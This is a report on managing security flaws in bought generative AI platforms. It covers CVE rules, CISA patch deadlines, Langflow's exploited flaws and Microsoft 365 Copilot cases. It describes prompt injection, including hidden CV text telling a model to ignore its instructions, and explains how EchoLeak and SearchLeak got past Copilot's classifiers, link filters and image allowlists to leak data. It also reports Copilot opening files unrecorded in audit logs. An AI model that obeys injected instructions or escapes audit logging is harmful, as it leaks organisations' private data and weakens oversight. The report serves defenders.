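# Managing security vulnerabilities in third-party generative AI platforms: patching, testing and vendor-supplied settings

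## What a bought AI platform consists of and how its vulnerabilities are managed

Vulnerability management is how an organisation finds security weaknesses in the software it depends on, decides which of them matter, and gets them fixed. A vulnerability is a weakness that lets someone make a system break its security rules, for instance by reading another person's files. The practice grew up around software that customers install and update themselves. It only partly fits generative AI, meaning software built on models that produce text, images or code, because much of what organisations buy runs on a vendor's machines. In *SAFE-AI*, guidance for the US research organisation MITRE, Kressel, Perrella and colleagues (2025) warned that training a large language model costs so much that most organisations will take one from somebody else "with little or no method of determining the risks" of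 running it.

### The layers of the product

A generative AI product is a stack of parts that may come from several companies. The model, at the bottom, is a very large file of numbers learned from training data. It takes in text and predicts what should come next. Serving software loads the model onto computers, receives requests and returns the answers. Application code provides the chat window and user accounts, and places the vendor's standing instructions in front of each question.

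Guardrails are filters or rules around the model, meant to block harmful inputs, outputs or actions. A guardrail can be a second model that checks the main model's answers, or a plain rule such as a ban on sending email outside the company. Connectors link the application to data and tools, such as a mailbox, a document store or a program that runs code. The customer's settings control who may log in, which connectors are on and what data those connectors can reach.

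The connectors largely determine how much damage an attack can do. Someone who fools a chatbot with no connectors gets only a bad answer, but if the chatbot is connected to a customer database, they may get the data. Misconfigured settings can do the same damage without an attacker. New Zealand Government's *Security and GenAI* describes a scenario in which a public agency tests its new chatbot and finds that the settings let it retrieve and share privileged information. The agency had labelled its sensitive documents, so it resolved the problem quickly, before launch.

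### Three forms of supply

A hosted service, such as ChatGPT or Claude, runs on the vendor's servers, and only the vendor can change its code or model. Other AI products are features inside larger software, such as a writing assistant in an office suite or an agent that answers tickets in a helpdesk system. The vendor of such a feature often rents the model from another company. The customer installs self-hosted software, such as Langflow, a tool for building AI workflows, and must update it. Platforms such as Amazon's Bedrock fall between these types, because the customer writes its own application but rents the models it uses.

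CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), from an industry coalition for AI security, divides the duties of vendor and customer by layer and form of supply. The power to see, test and fix each layer divides along similar lines:

| Layer | Hosted service | AI feature inside other software | Self-hosted software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | See and fix: vendor. Test: vendor; customer only by sending prompts | See and fix: model supplier. Test: supplier and software vendor; customer only by sending prompts | See and test: customer, if it holds the model file. Fix: model supplier retrains; customer can adapt or replace |
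| Serving software | See, test and fix: vendor | See, test and fix: model supplier or its cloud host | See and test: customer. Fix: maintainers write the update, customer installs it |
| Application code | See and fix: vendor. Test: vendor; customer from outside, within the vendor's terms | See and fix: software vendor. Test: software vendor; customer from outside, within its terms | See: customer, if the source is open. Test: customer. Fix: maintainers write the update, customer installs it |
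| Guardrails | See and fix: vendor; customer adjusts what the vendor exposes. Test: both | See and fix: split between model supplier and software vendor. Test: all three | See, test and fix: customer, for those it runs |
| Connectors | See and fix: vendor for the code, customer for what they may reach. Test: both | See and fix: software vendor for the code, customer for permissions. Test: both | See and test: customer. Fix: customer, with updates from maintainers |
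| Customer settings | See, test and fix: customer, starting from the vendor's defaults | See, test and fix: customer, where the software offers the control | See, test and fix: customer, including exposure to the internet |

"See" means less for the model than for the other layers. A customer who holds the model file can copy it and probe it freely, but cannot tell from it what the model will do with a given email. Kressel and colleagues call models "essentially opaque". The bottom row is always at least partly the customer's responsibility. Microsoft makes its customers responsible for identity, devices and access in every form of supply.

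CoSAI wants exactly one accountable party for each component, but this is difficult for hosted applications, where its own matrix marks four of the five layers as shared. In its example, an attacker tricks a chatbot into exposing personal data. The model provider is accountable for the model's susceptibility to the attack and for documenting it, and the platform provider for keeping one customer's processes separate from another's. The application developer is accountable for the guardrails and for the access controls that should have kept the chatbot away from the data. The organisation that deployed the chatbot is accountable for classifying the data and deciding what the chatbot could access. When an AI feature is built into other software, these could be four separate organisations, and the deploying organisation may have a contract with only one of the other three.

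### The vulnerability management cycle

The cycle begins with an inventory, since nobody can repair software they do not know they have. For an AI product, a useful entry covers the model, connectors and settings as well as the product's name and version. Outside chatbots that staff use without approval are missing from the inventory. Components inside products are also hard to track. According to the CVE Program's (2026) notes from a July 2026 forum, Aubrey Olandt of the software company Red Hat described how inconsistent names and incomplete identifiers make it hard to connect a flaw in a component with the products that contain it.

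The next stage is discovery, when the vendor, an outside researcher, the customer's own testers or an attacker finds a weakness. If the weakness becomes public, it normally receives a number in the public Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue, such as CVE-2004-2761. Authorised organisations assign the numbers, and many of them are vendors numbering flaws in their own products. A scanner can compare the versions of self-hosted software on the customer's machines with the catalogue, but it cannot do this for a hosted service, where it has no installed version to read.

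The vulnerabilities an AI customer can expect to find in the CVE catalogue depend on its rules, the latest of which took effect on 25 August 2026. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), nobody may refuse a number solely because a product is a cloud service or uses AI. Insecure default settings should count as vulnerabilities, although the rules note that such decisions lead to disputes. The ability to bypass an "inherently imperfect" detection technique usually should not count, which on a natural reading excludes many ways around a guardrail. Assigners must not number a flaw they intend to keep private unless it is already public or soon will be. The rules recommend but do not require disclosure of flaws that could cause significant harm, so a vendor can fix a flaw on its own servers without disclosing it, leaving no entry in the catalogue.

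The third step is to rate the flaw's severity, usually with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. Scores of 9 and above count as critical. The base score combines how easily an attacker could exploit the flaw with how much harm would follow. It does not account for how a particular customer runs the product, such as on the open internet or on a locked internal network.

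That is why setting priorities is a separate step. Since 2021 CISA, the US government's cyber security agency, has kept the KEV catalogue, a list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), a directive binding on US federal civilian agencies, built a wider scheme on this list in June 2026. It replaces a single score with four questions: whether the affected system is publicly exposed, whether the flaw is in the KEV catalogue, whether an attacker can automate every step of the attack, and whether the attacker would gain partial or total control. CISA publishes answers to the last three for every CVE, so agencies have to work out only their own exposure.

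SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk* reports that agencies have three days to fix a KEV flaw in a publicly exposed system if attackers can automate the attack or gain total control, and 14 or 60 days to fix lower-risk flaws. Agencies must start meeting these deadlines by 7 December 2026. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), called them "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" and noted that the guidance does not cover flaws that have no patch, or that attackers use before CISA has listed them. Kevin Greene of the security company BeyondTrust welcomed the move away from CVSS but told SecurityWeek that the scheme rates each flaw by its effect on one component, without accounting for what an attacker can reach from there. This objection seems especially relevant to AI products,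 because a flaw that does little damage in an isolated chatbot can do serious harm in one that can access a mailbox. The KEV catalogue also identifies flaws by CVE number, so a hosted service's flaws without one cannot appear in it.

Repair, the fifth step, depends on who hosts the software. A customer who hosts it installs an update, or changes a setting or disconnects the product until an update exists. The vendor of a hosted service makes a server-side fix, a repair on its own servers that leaves the customer nothing to install. Amazon Web Services (AWS) made such a fix to Kiro Web, its hosted coding service, according to a November 2026 record at CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre. The flaw could let an outsider run commands in a subscriber's environment when the AI agent used certain models. The record ends with "No customer action is required." SecurityWeek's *Google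 Cloud to Assign CVEs to Critical Vulnerabilities* reports that Google Cloud has likewise undertaken to assign CVE numbers to its critical flaws even when customers have nothing to do, and to tag those flaws "exclusively-hosted-service".

Hosted vendors face some outside pressure. FedRAMP (2026), the US programme that certifies cloud services for government use, judged the monthly scans that most of its older certifications rely on "insufficient" under the new directive. From 7 December 2026, it requires certified services to follow rules aligned with CISA's deadlines, with a grace period to 7 March 2027. Vendors need not fully repair a flaw if they mitigate it enough that attackers can no longer reach it from the internet or automate the attack.

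AI tools have made flaws much easier to find, and the people who repair them are now under strain. Speakers at the CVE Program forum described maintainers struggling with duplicates and false alarms alongside the real reports. Deana O'Meara of the chipmaker NVIDIA said the difficulty had moved from finding vulnerabilities to validating and fixing them. AI also helps with repairs. Chris Nims of the bank Capital One reported that about 80 per cent of the AI-written fixes under discussion needed no human changes, though people still reviewed them.

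The last step is to check the repair. The customer confirms that the new version is running, repeats the original attack if it can, and looks for signs that an attacker got in before the fix. CISA (2026) requires this search in designated cases, because a patch does not remove an intruder who is already inside. Fixes can also be incomplete, and the CVE rules allow a new number for the remaining weakness. With a hosted service, the customer may be able to repeat the attack if it knows the details and the vendor's terms permit the test. Otherwise it has to rely on the vendor's assurance that the fix works.

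### Prompt injection

The whole cycle assumes that a flaw can be fixed. That assumption is less reliable for prompt injection, which is text, often hidden in a document or email, that a model wrongly follows as an instruction.

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives a mild example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A recruiter's system has a model assess whether a CV meets a job's requirements, and pastes the CV in after the instructions. One candidate has added hidden text telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions and approve the CV for interview. The model may well comply, even though the candidate never had access to the recruiter's system and wrote no code.

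SQL injection, the comparison in the title, is a much older attack in which someone types a database command into an ordinary web form and a badly written program passes it to the database, which runs it. Programmers can close this hole by properly separating the command from the user's data, so that the database never treats the data as a command. A language model has no such separation. It receives the recruiter's request and the candidate's CV as one run of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. Developers can make attacks harder by training the model to give some text priority or by marking the CV as data. Filters for known phrases help little, since an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection can be.

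His advice is to treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", an assistant that a stranger can trick into misusing its privileges, and to limit those privileges with ordinary code. A model reading a stranger's email should be able to do no more than the stranger could. This fix changes the application and its connectors but leaves the model as easy to trick as before.

The distinction affects which flaws get a number in the CVE catalogue. NVIDIA argues that numbers should go to flaws in applications and frameworks, and that a model's statistical tendencies, including its susceptibility to hostile inputs, are not vulnerabilities in the catalogue's sense. NVIDIA supplies AI models and so has an interest in the answer, but a working group reporting to the CVE Board, which oversees the catalogue, also stressed that most issues arise in the applications. Prompt injection can still get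 a number when it opens a definite path to harm in a product, as it did with EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. The Kiro Web entry carries two weakness labels, one for injecting operating-system commands and one for failing to neutralise text before it reaches a language model. Programmers have an established fix for the first but not for the second. When a vendor says it has fixed a prompt injection flaw, customers should therefore ask whether it removed the path to harm or only made the model less susceptible to hostile inputs.

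### Penetration tests and red teaming

Vendors often answer such doubts by pointing to their security testing, particularly penetration tests and red teaming. A penetration test is an authorised, time-limited attempt to break into a defined system. The testers agree in advance which addresses and accounts they may attack, look for faults such as a missing access check, and report how to reproduce what they find. In red teaming, people or programs act as attackers. For AI, this includes trying to misdirect the model with hidden instructions or by steering it gradually through conversation.

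Penetration testing and AI red teaming produce different kinds of results. A penetration tester who finds a missing access check can confirm its repair by trying again. An AI red team often has to report how frequently an attack worked, because most products choose the model's words partly at random, and a model may resist a hostile prompt nine times and follow it on the tenth. A penetration test of an AI product could also finish without anyone sending the model a hostile prompt, while a red team could spend weeks on the model without looking at the login page. CoSAI lists adversarial testing separately for the model, the platform and the application. A vendor's statement that its product "has undergone red teaming" does not identify which of these the testers attacked.

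### The customer's four questions

The customer has four questions to answer. Is the product flawed, either in its code or in how its model responds to hostile text? Has the flaw been fixed, and does the fix remove the weakness or only make it harder to exploit? Is the product set up safely, given that the vendor chose the defaults and the customer chose what to connect? How can the customer find out? Customers can investigate much of this themselves if they host the software, but with a hosted service they depend largely on what the vendor discloses and what outsiders find.

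## Vulnerability records for AI software that customers run themselves

Public vulnerability records are most useful for self-hosted software, because customers can check their installed versions against them. But these records can be wrong. Attackers exploited one flaw in Langflow, an open-source workflow tool, in 2025 and another in 2026, and several public records listed the wrong release as the fix for the second flaw.

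### The Langflow case

Langflow's users build an AI application by joining boxes on a screen. A box can contain Python code, which the server runs. The server needs passwords and access keys for whatever it connects to, such as a database, a cloud account or a model from OpenAI or Anthropic. Anyone who can run their own code on the server can probably read those credentials and use them to get into the connected systems.

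The first flaw, CVE-2025-3248, allowed that. The developers reportedly fixed it by requiring a login to use the vulnerable function, without changing the unsafe way it ran code. The fix therefore did not protect any other function that ran code the same way.

The second flaw, CVE-2026-33017, was in a function that lets people without accounts run workflows the owner has made public. The function also accepted code from the visitor and ran it with no isolation. Requiring a login would have defeated the function's purpose, so this time the developers had to change how the code ran. The dates below come from *CVE-2026-33017* (2026), a report by Sysdig, a cloud security company that watched the attacks; SC Media's *Critical Langflow AI bug exploited within 20 hours added to CISA list*; and *Langflow CVE-2026-33017*, which describes a test by Engelberg and Ouzan (2026) for the software company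 JFrog.

| Date (times in UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | CISA adds the first flaw, CVE-2025-3248, to the KEV catalogue |
| 17 March 2026, 20:05 | The advisory for CVE-2026-33017 appears on GitHub |
| 18 March, 16:04 | First attack on one of Sysdig's decoy servers, 19 hours 59 minutes later |
| 18 March, 20:55 | An attacker begins copying keys and settings from a decoy |
| 25 March | CISA adds CVE-2026-33017 to the KEV catalogue |
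| 26 March | JFrog reports that release 1.8.2, widely listed as fixed, is still exploitable |
| 8 April | Deadline for US federal agencies to fix the flaw |

Within hours of the advisory, Sysdig had set up decoys running vulnerable copies of Langflow at several cloud providers. Over 48 hours it recorded attacks from six internet addresses. Four of them sent identical code, and the other two sent stolen data to the same server, so there may have been only two attackers. Nobody had yet published ready-made attack code on GitHub, but the advisory named the vulnerable function and explained how the flaw worked, which was enough for attackers to write their own.

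Sysdig observed attacks on its own decoys. The first attack on a real customer may have come earlier, and the keys Sysdig saw stolen were its own. Its report is therefore good evidence of how fast the attackers moved and what they were after, but it doesn't show how many Langflow customers lost data.

### Which release held the fix

A customer reading about the flaw in late March would have concluded that it should install release 1.8.2. Langflow's release notes mentioned a fix, and the US National Vulnerability Database and GitHub's advisory database both listed 1.8.2 as safe. But the maintainers' own advisory gave 1.9.0 as the first repaired version, and they had not yet released it.

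Engelberg and Ouzan looked through the code changes in 1.8.2 and could not find the fix. They then ran public attack code against the two standard installations of that release, and it worked on both. The maintainers confirmed that the fix was in 1.9.0 and quickly corrected the list of affected versions. Until 1.9.0 came out, JFrog recommended a nightly build, an automatic snapshot of unfinished work, after checking that the attack failed against one.

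Errors like this tend to spread because databases copy from one another and scanners copy from the databases. OSV's *CVE-2026-33017*, an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, includes the 1.8.2 release page among its links to fixes. A scanner that relied on a record like this would have marked a vulnerable server as fixed. The customer could have discovered the error only by comparing the maintainers' advisory with the databases, or by running the attack against its own copy of the software, which few customers are equipped to do.

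Another Langflow fix from the same period was also incomplete. According to *CVE-2026-33309*, a record published by the vulnerability-scanning company Tenable, the developers had fixed an earlier file-upload flaw by checking file names at one entry point, but the underlying storage code still did not check where it was writing. Someone with an account could bypass the file-name check, write files anywhere on the machine and then run code. Release 1.9.0 also included a new fix for this flaw.

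### How long a monthly patch cycle leaves a customer exposed

Suppose a customer installs updates every 30 days and an advisory is equally likely to appear on any day of that cycle. The customer then waits 15 days on average, and 30 at worst, to install the update. If attacks begin 20 hours after the advisory, as they did here, the customer is exposed to them for about 14 days on average and just over 29 at worst.

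A customer that updates on the first of each month would have patched this flaw on 1 April, 14 days after the first observed attack. One that follows Microsoft's practice of updating on the second Tuesday of the month would have patched it on 14 April, 27 days after that attack. Sysdig puts the median time for organisations to install a patch at about 20 days, which would have meant 19 days of exposure.

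All of these figures assume that the update worked. If 1.8.2 was still the newest release on 1 April, as it had been on 26 March, the first customer would have installed it and remained exposed until its next scheduled update on 1 May, 44 days after the first attack.

### Time from disclosure to attack, and the part played by AI

Langflow seems to be part of a trend, though its size is uncertain. Sysdig cites the Zero Day Clock, a project covering more than 83,000 CVEs, which found that the median time from disclosure to exploitation fell from 771 days in 2018 to hours in 2024. This median covers only exploited flaws, and most flaws are never exploited. If the project groups flaws by year of disclosure, the median will also make exploitation in recent years look faster than it was, since a flaw disclosed in late 2024 had been public for less than 771 days by March 2026. The project's other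 figures do not depend on slow cases in the same way. By 2023, attackers had a working exploit within a day of disclosure for 44 per cent of the flaws they exploited.

It is harder to tell how much of this is due to AI. Agnidipta Sarkar of the security company ColorTokens told SC Media that Langflow's attackers were "AI-accelerated" and that the practice of patching within 30 days, or 15 for critical flaws, was probably over. The second claim follows from the dates, whatever tools the attackers used. Sysdig's evidence for the first is thin. The company found traces of nuclei, an ordinary scanning program, running what was probably a privately written attack template, along with some custom scripts. Somebody may have used a language model to write them, but the recorded traffic doesn't show whether anyone did.

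*Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) offers better evidence that AI can turn a disclosure into an attack, because it describes a tool built to do something close to that. The researchers asked whether a flaw disclosed in one AI project was likely to exist in others, since AI projects often rebuild the same functions independently. They collected 688 code repositories for AI infrastructure and, separately, 251 publicly disclosed vulnerabilities in 18 projects. Similar flaws recurred in similar functions. For instance, 11 flaws in seven projects let an attacker make the server fetch an address the attacker chose, and nine flaws in five projects involved unsafe loading of model files.

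Their tool, InfraScope, looks for equivalents of a known flaw in other projects. One AI agent works out what makes the known flaw exploitable, and a second searches the parts of another project that do a similar job. A third checks each candidate and, where it can set the software up safely, writes a test attack and runs it in an isolated container. The researchers gave InfraScope eight known flaws and 20 repositories, including Langflow's. It reported 31 candidates, of which 24 were real.

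One vulnerability it found was in ms-swift, a tool for training models. The record CVE-2025-53002 described how a competing tool, LLaMA-Factory, could be made to load a malicious file supplied by a user. ms-swift had the same weakness, but the file reached the vulnerable step by a different route, so a search for similar code could easily have missed it. A customer running ms-swift would have had no reason to read LLaMA-Factory's advisory.

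InfraScope ran on DeepSeek-V3.2, a model that anyone can download, so attackers could build the same kind of tool. An advisory about a competing product is therefore also a warning about the product a customer runs, and the customer could reasonably ask its supplier whether anyone has checked for the same flaw.

### Flaws that need a language model

Most of the flaws described so far are familiar types of flaw in new products. For example, an attacker could exploit CVE-2026-33017 on a Langflow server with no language model connected. Other flaws can be exploited only through a model. OSV's *CVE-2026-33873* describes one in Langflow's built-in assistant, which writes code for new components. The server ran the generated code while checking it, so an attacker who could influence what the model wrote might be able to run their own code on the server.

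Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, tried to measure how common this second kind is. They took 230 open-source components from huntr, a platform that pays people to find flaws in AI software, and collected every matching record from three public databases, leaving 2,888 after they removed duplicates. Five researchers read the descriptions, attack code and patches. They judged that only 116 of the records had a real connection with language models, and only 41 of those vulnerabilities needed the model's involvement to work. The 116 records make up their dataset, LiLCVE.

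The 75 that do not need a model can still be serious. One of the paper's examples is a flaw in LiteLLM, a gateway that passes an organisation's requests to many different models. The flaw let a user influence where the gateway sent its requests. A gateway has to hold a key for each model supplier, and often for every team in the organisation, so a single ordinary web flaw can expose accounts at several suppliers.

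Of the 41 that do need a model, 20 involved running code that the model had written, another seven involved database queries it had written, and seven more involved the model choosing or directing a tool. Just over half of the 41 were rated critical, a higher share than among the other 75. The gap is given as 15.5 percentage points in the paper's abstract but 28.8 in its main text.

The researchers then tested whether AI could repair the flaws. They combined five repair agents with four models, and counted a repair as successful only if the software still built, every test attack failed and the normal functions still worked. The attacks replayed recorded malicious outputs instead of calling a live model, so they tested whether the surrounding code, the part that programmers can fix, could contain a manipulated model.

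On average the agents repaired 25.8 per cent of the 41 flaws, 10.8 percentage points less than for the other 75. Capital One's Chris Nims gave a far higher figure, saying that 80 per cent of AI-written fixes needed no human changes, but he was not talking about this type of flaw. Agents using GPT-4o, the oldest of the four models, averaged about 10 per cent, and those using GPT-5.2-Codex about 36 per cent. The best combination of agent and model repaired 22 of the 41. Newer models would probably do better, so the gap between the two groups of flaws is more informative than the average.

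Some of that gap may have other causes. Before adjustment, the odds of a successful repair for flaws that needed a model were about 0.58 times the odds for other flaws. Adjusting for severity, programming language and the other measured factors raised the ratio to 0.78. Ma and colleagues take this as confirmation that flaws needing a model are harder to fix, but the measured factors also seem to account for a fair part of the difference. The developers' own repairs are consistent with these flaws being harder to fix, with a median of 43 changed lines compared with 14 for other flaws.

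The failed repairs are perhaps the most useful part of the study for a customer. In one case, a model wrote database queries that could create files on the server. The repair agent blocked a list of dangerous words, which also blocked harmless queries containing those words. The human developers had instead made the database itself block that action. In another case, the agent cleaned the model's output on one route to the user's screen but missed a second, whereas the developers cleaned it at the point of display.

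Langflow's incomplete repairs followed the same pattern. A check placed in front of an unsafe operation is quick to write and stops the reported attack, but someone may still find another way to reach the operation. Customers reading a release note should ask whether the developers changed the unsafe operation itself or only blocked one way of reaching it. If the source is open, a competent programmer can often tell from the patch.

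### Patch deadlines

CISA's deadline for CVE-2026-33017 was 8 April, three weeks after the first observed attack. It followed the old rule, which gave agencies 14 days for any newer flaw in the KEV catalogue. BOD 26-04, the June 2026 directive, sets the deadline by four questions instead. Summaries of the result disagree. Wiley Rein's *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* mentions an investigation for signs of intrusion only for flaws that meet all four criteria, while Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026) requires one for every KEV flaw that gives total control. Neither is quite right, going by the full set of combinations in CERT/CC's *HOW TO USE THE CISA RESPONSE TIMELINE SSVC DECISION TREE*, a guide from the vulnerability coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University:

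| | Automatable, total control | Not automatable, total control | Automatable, partial control | Not automatable, partial control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In KEV, publicly exposed | 3 days and investigation | 3 days and investigation | 3 days | 14 days |
| In KEV, not exposed | 3 days and investigation | 14 days | 14 days | 14 days |
| Not in KEV, publicly exposed | 3 days | 14 days | 14 days | 60 days |
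| Not in KEV, not exposed | 60 days | Next major upgrade | 60 days | Next major upgrade |

A system is publicly exposed if strangers can reach it over a public network, wherever it is physically located. A flaw is automatable if attackers can reliably automate every step from finding targets to breaking in. Attackers have total control if they can control everything the software does or access all the information on the system.

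These definitions fit Langflow's 2026 flaw well, but they are harder to apply to flaws that can only be exploited through a language model. The guide classes a flaw as partial if it offers only a small random chance of total control. An attack that depends on a model following the attacker's instructions may work one time in ten, so CISA could reasonably rate the flaw as partial and not reliably automatable. But an attacker who can try a hundred times would almost certainly succeed.

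The days are calendar days. According to ENKVA's *CISA's BOD 26-04 rewrites the KEV patch clock* (2026), a security newsletter, the count starts when CISA lists the flaw or when the agency finds it on one of its systems, whichever comes first. CISA did not list the Langflow flaw until a week after the first attack, so the second condition would have mattered. An agency that found the flaw on a publicly exposed server on 17 March would have had until 20 March. Even that deadline would have fallen two days after the attacks began and at least six days before any official release contained the fix.

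CISA set short deadlines even before the binding date of 7 December. ENKVA counted three-day deadlines for four of the five flaws that CISA listed between 11 and 16 June. On 27 October, DiMolfetta (2026) reported another deadline of a few days in *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws*. PHP is a programming language used by many websites.

The scheme is also meant to save work. Tenable reports that in a trial at one large agency, only 1 per cent of cases fell into the three-day group and more than 60 per cent could wait for the next major upgrade. But the scheme depends on CISA's ratings, and Garrity, in *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA’s Accelerated Remediation Timelines*, found that only 45.8 per cent of CVEs had them when the directive came out. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells its own ratings and so gains if CISA's coverage looks poor. Still,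 a customer copying the scheme should expect to rate many flaws itself, particularly in smaller AI projects.

It is debatable whether private customers should copy CISA's timetable. CISA's Chris Butera, quoted by AFCEA, a defence and security association, said that the agency encourages all organisations to treat its directives as best practice. Wiley Rein warned that companies might wrongly assume the timetable is mandatory for everyone. A small company with one engineer cannot work like a federal agency, but it can still use the timetable to decide which updates to do first.

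### Patching quickly without breaking things

An update to an AI tool can break working systems by changing how the tool calls a model or a database, and a customer with dozens of workflows built on the old version can quickly lose all of them. Many organisations therefore test an update on a copy of the system before installing it. The LiLCVE experiments give some idea of the risk when AI writes a fix under pressure. Depending on the agent, 11 to 25 per cent of the failed repairs stopped the attack but damaged normal functions, and 27 to 44 per cent kept the functions working but left some form of the attack possible.

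In late March, Langflow's customers could keep a release that attackers were exploiting or move to an unfinished nightly build. They could also take the server off the public internet or switch off public workflows until a general release arrived. Sysdig recommended both of these measures where no patch was available, and also advised replacing the keys on any server that had been exposed.

Taking a server off the internet is quick and easy to reverse, and it gives the customer time to test the update properly. For a flaw like this one, it seems to be the right first step for almost any customer, since making an internal AI tool unavailable to outsiders for a week does less damage than having cloud keys stolen. Customers have much less reason to hurry when a flaw gives only partial control of an internal system and nobody is known to have exploited it. In that case, a rushed update may well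 be riskier than waiting.

A server isolated from the internet still needs patching. Under CISA's scheme, taking a Langflow server off the internet before the flaw entered the KEV catalogue would have extended the deadline from three days to 60. Once the flaw was in the catalogue, the deadline would have been three days whether or not the server was on the internet, presumably because an intruder who gets into the network another way can still reach the server, and attackers are known to have the means to exploit the flaw.

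### What CVE counts cannot show

The number of CVE entries for a product depends heavily on how hard people have looked for flaws, so it is an unreliable way to compare two products. The 251 disclosed flaws that Dong and colleagues collected came from 18 projects. The hundreds of other AI projects they surveyed are unlikely to have all been free of flaws. More likely, few people had examined them. Platforms like huntr widen the differences in counts because they pay for flaws in some products and not in others.

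A project's count of vulnerability records also rises when its developers disclose flaws openly. Langflow got a new CVE number for its incomplete upload repair because someone reported the remaining weakness and the project published it. A project that repaired the same weakness without disclosing it would have fewer records. CVE numbers also take time to be assigned. InfraScope found more than 20 previously unknown flaws, but when the paper appeared, developers had acknowledged 11 of them and only four had CVE numbers.

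Industry-wide counts of "AI vulnerabilities" can also be far too high if they rely on product names. Ma and colleagues found 2,888 records by searching for product names, but careful reading left 41 in which a language model played a necessary part. The search total would therefore be about 70 times too high for assessing what models add to the risk.

A customer choosing between products can learn more from the dates and patches behind the entries than from the number of entries. The dates and patches show how long the developers took to release a fix, whether the first fix worked, and whether the same kind of flaw came back. Langflow's record is poor on the last two points, which customers can see only because the project's code and advisories are public.

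## Case reports from hosted assistants that only the vendor can patch

Only Microsoft can read the code of Microsoft 365 Copilot or install a fix for it. Customers learn about its flaws from Microsoft's short notices and from longer accounts by the people who found them. Copilot is an assistant built into Outlook, Word, Teams and Microsoft's other office software. It draws its answers from emails, files and messages that the user already has permission to open, so a flaw in it can expose much of what an organisation keeps private.

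Microsoft handled three Copilot flaws from 2025 and 2026 differently. Aim Security, a start-up, found EchoLeak, and Varonis, a data security company, found SearchLeak. Zack Korman of the training company Pistachio found that Copilot sometimes opened a file without recording this in the customer's audit log. The EchoLeak dates below come mainly from *EchoLeak* (2025), a case study by Reddy and Gujral. The SearchLeak entries come from Microsoft's customer notice, *CVE-2026-42824* (2026), and the entries on the audit log flaw come from Korman's own account for Pistachio, *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*.

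| | EchoLeak | SearchLeak | Audit log flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported to Microsoft | January 2025 | Date not public | 4 July 2025 |
| Fixed | May 2025, after a first attempt in April | By 4 June 2026 | 17 August 2025 |
| CVE | CVE-2025-32711, published 11 June 2025 | CVE-2026-42824, published 4 June 2026 | None |
| Microsoft's own rating | Critical | Critical | Important |
| CVSS score | Microsoft 9.3, US National Vulnerability Database 7.5 | Microsoft 6.5, US National Vulnerability Database 7.5 | None |
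| What Microsoft told customers | Already fixed, not exploited, no action needed | Already fixed, not exploited, no action needed | Nothing |

The SearchLeak date is missing, so customers cannot tell how long Microsoft took to fix the flaw. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-42824* (2026) shows that Microsoft reserved the CVE number on 30 April. GCVE's *CVE-2026-42827* (2026), the record of a different Copilot flaw, has a reservation time one thousandth of a second later. Microsoft evidently reserves numbers in batches, so the reservation date does not show when it learned of SearchLeak.

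Microsoft took about five months to fix the EchoLeak flaw in Copilot, according to Aim, the company that found it. Aim's co-founder, Adir Gruss, called that very slow in Goldman's *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (2025). He attributed the delay partly to the flaw's novelty, since Microsoft had to find the right teams and explain the problem to them. Microsoft tried a fix in April, then found further problems around the flaw in May. Aim withheld its findings until the repair was complete.

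Attackers could read the Langflow advisory before customers could install a working release. By contrast, EchoLeak left customers unknowingly exposed for months, but the published attack no longer worked by the time attackers could read about the flaw.

### Which defences failed

An attacker could exploit EchoLeak just by emailing an employee. If Copilot later retrieved that email while answering one of the employee's questions, it could follow the instructions inside, pick out confidential material and send it to the attacker without the employee clicking on anything.

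Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, explained how several safeguards failed to prevent this. A classifier screened incoming text for instructions aimed at the assistant, but it could not reliably tell these from ordinary requests to a colleague. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but it recognised only some link formats. The browser loaded images only from approved sites, but some of those were Microsoft services that would fetch material from any address. The attacker could also stop Copilot from naming the documents behind an answer, as it normally does, which left the employee with little to notice.

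Together, these weaknesses let a stranger take data out of the company by sending an email, though none looks alarming alone. A model that follows a stranger's instructions but cannot send anything out will give its user an odd answer. A gap in a link filter does little harm if nobody can get a secret into the link. Many useful services fetch outside pages.

SearchLeak worked in a similar way, except that the victim had to click one link. The link led to a genuine Microsoft address, so ordinary link filters were unlikely to block it. Taler (2026) explained in *SearchLeak* that Copilot's search page treated text in the link as instructions. A clean-up step was meant to make the answer harmless, but it ran only once the answer was complete, and the browser displayed the answer as it arrived. The list of approved image sites should then have kept the data in, but it included Microsoft's search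 engine Bing, which would contact an outside address on request.

Taler points out that the attack needed all three weaknesses. Two of them, the badly timed clean-up and the overly permissive Bing service, are types of web flaw that programmers have known about for years. The model gave an outsider a way to reach them. A security team rating each weakness separately might reasonably have given all three a low priority, which is much the same problem that Kevin Greene saw in CISA's scheme.

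Bing was already on the list of approved sites that Ravia published in 2025, though this doesn't prove that anyone could have misused it then. EchoLeak had shown that data can leak through an approved site if that site will fetch from any address. Checking every site on the list for this behaviour would probably have identified Bing.

Microsoft had also been warned about a similar one-click flaw, Reprompt, which Varonis found in the consumer version of Copilot. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* reports that Microsoft learned of Reprompt in August 2025 and patched it in January 2026. Taler's team was surprised that the same technique worked in the business version, which was supposed to have stronger guardrails. InfraScope had found flaws recurring across unrelated open-source projects, whereas here a similar flaw recurred in two products from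 the same company.

### Disagreement over severity

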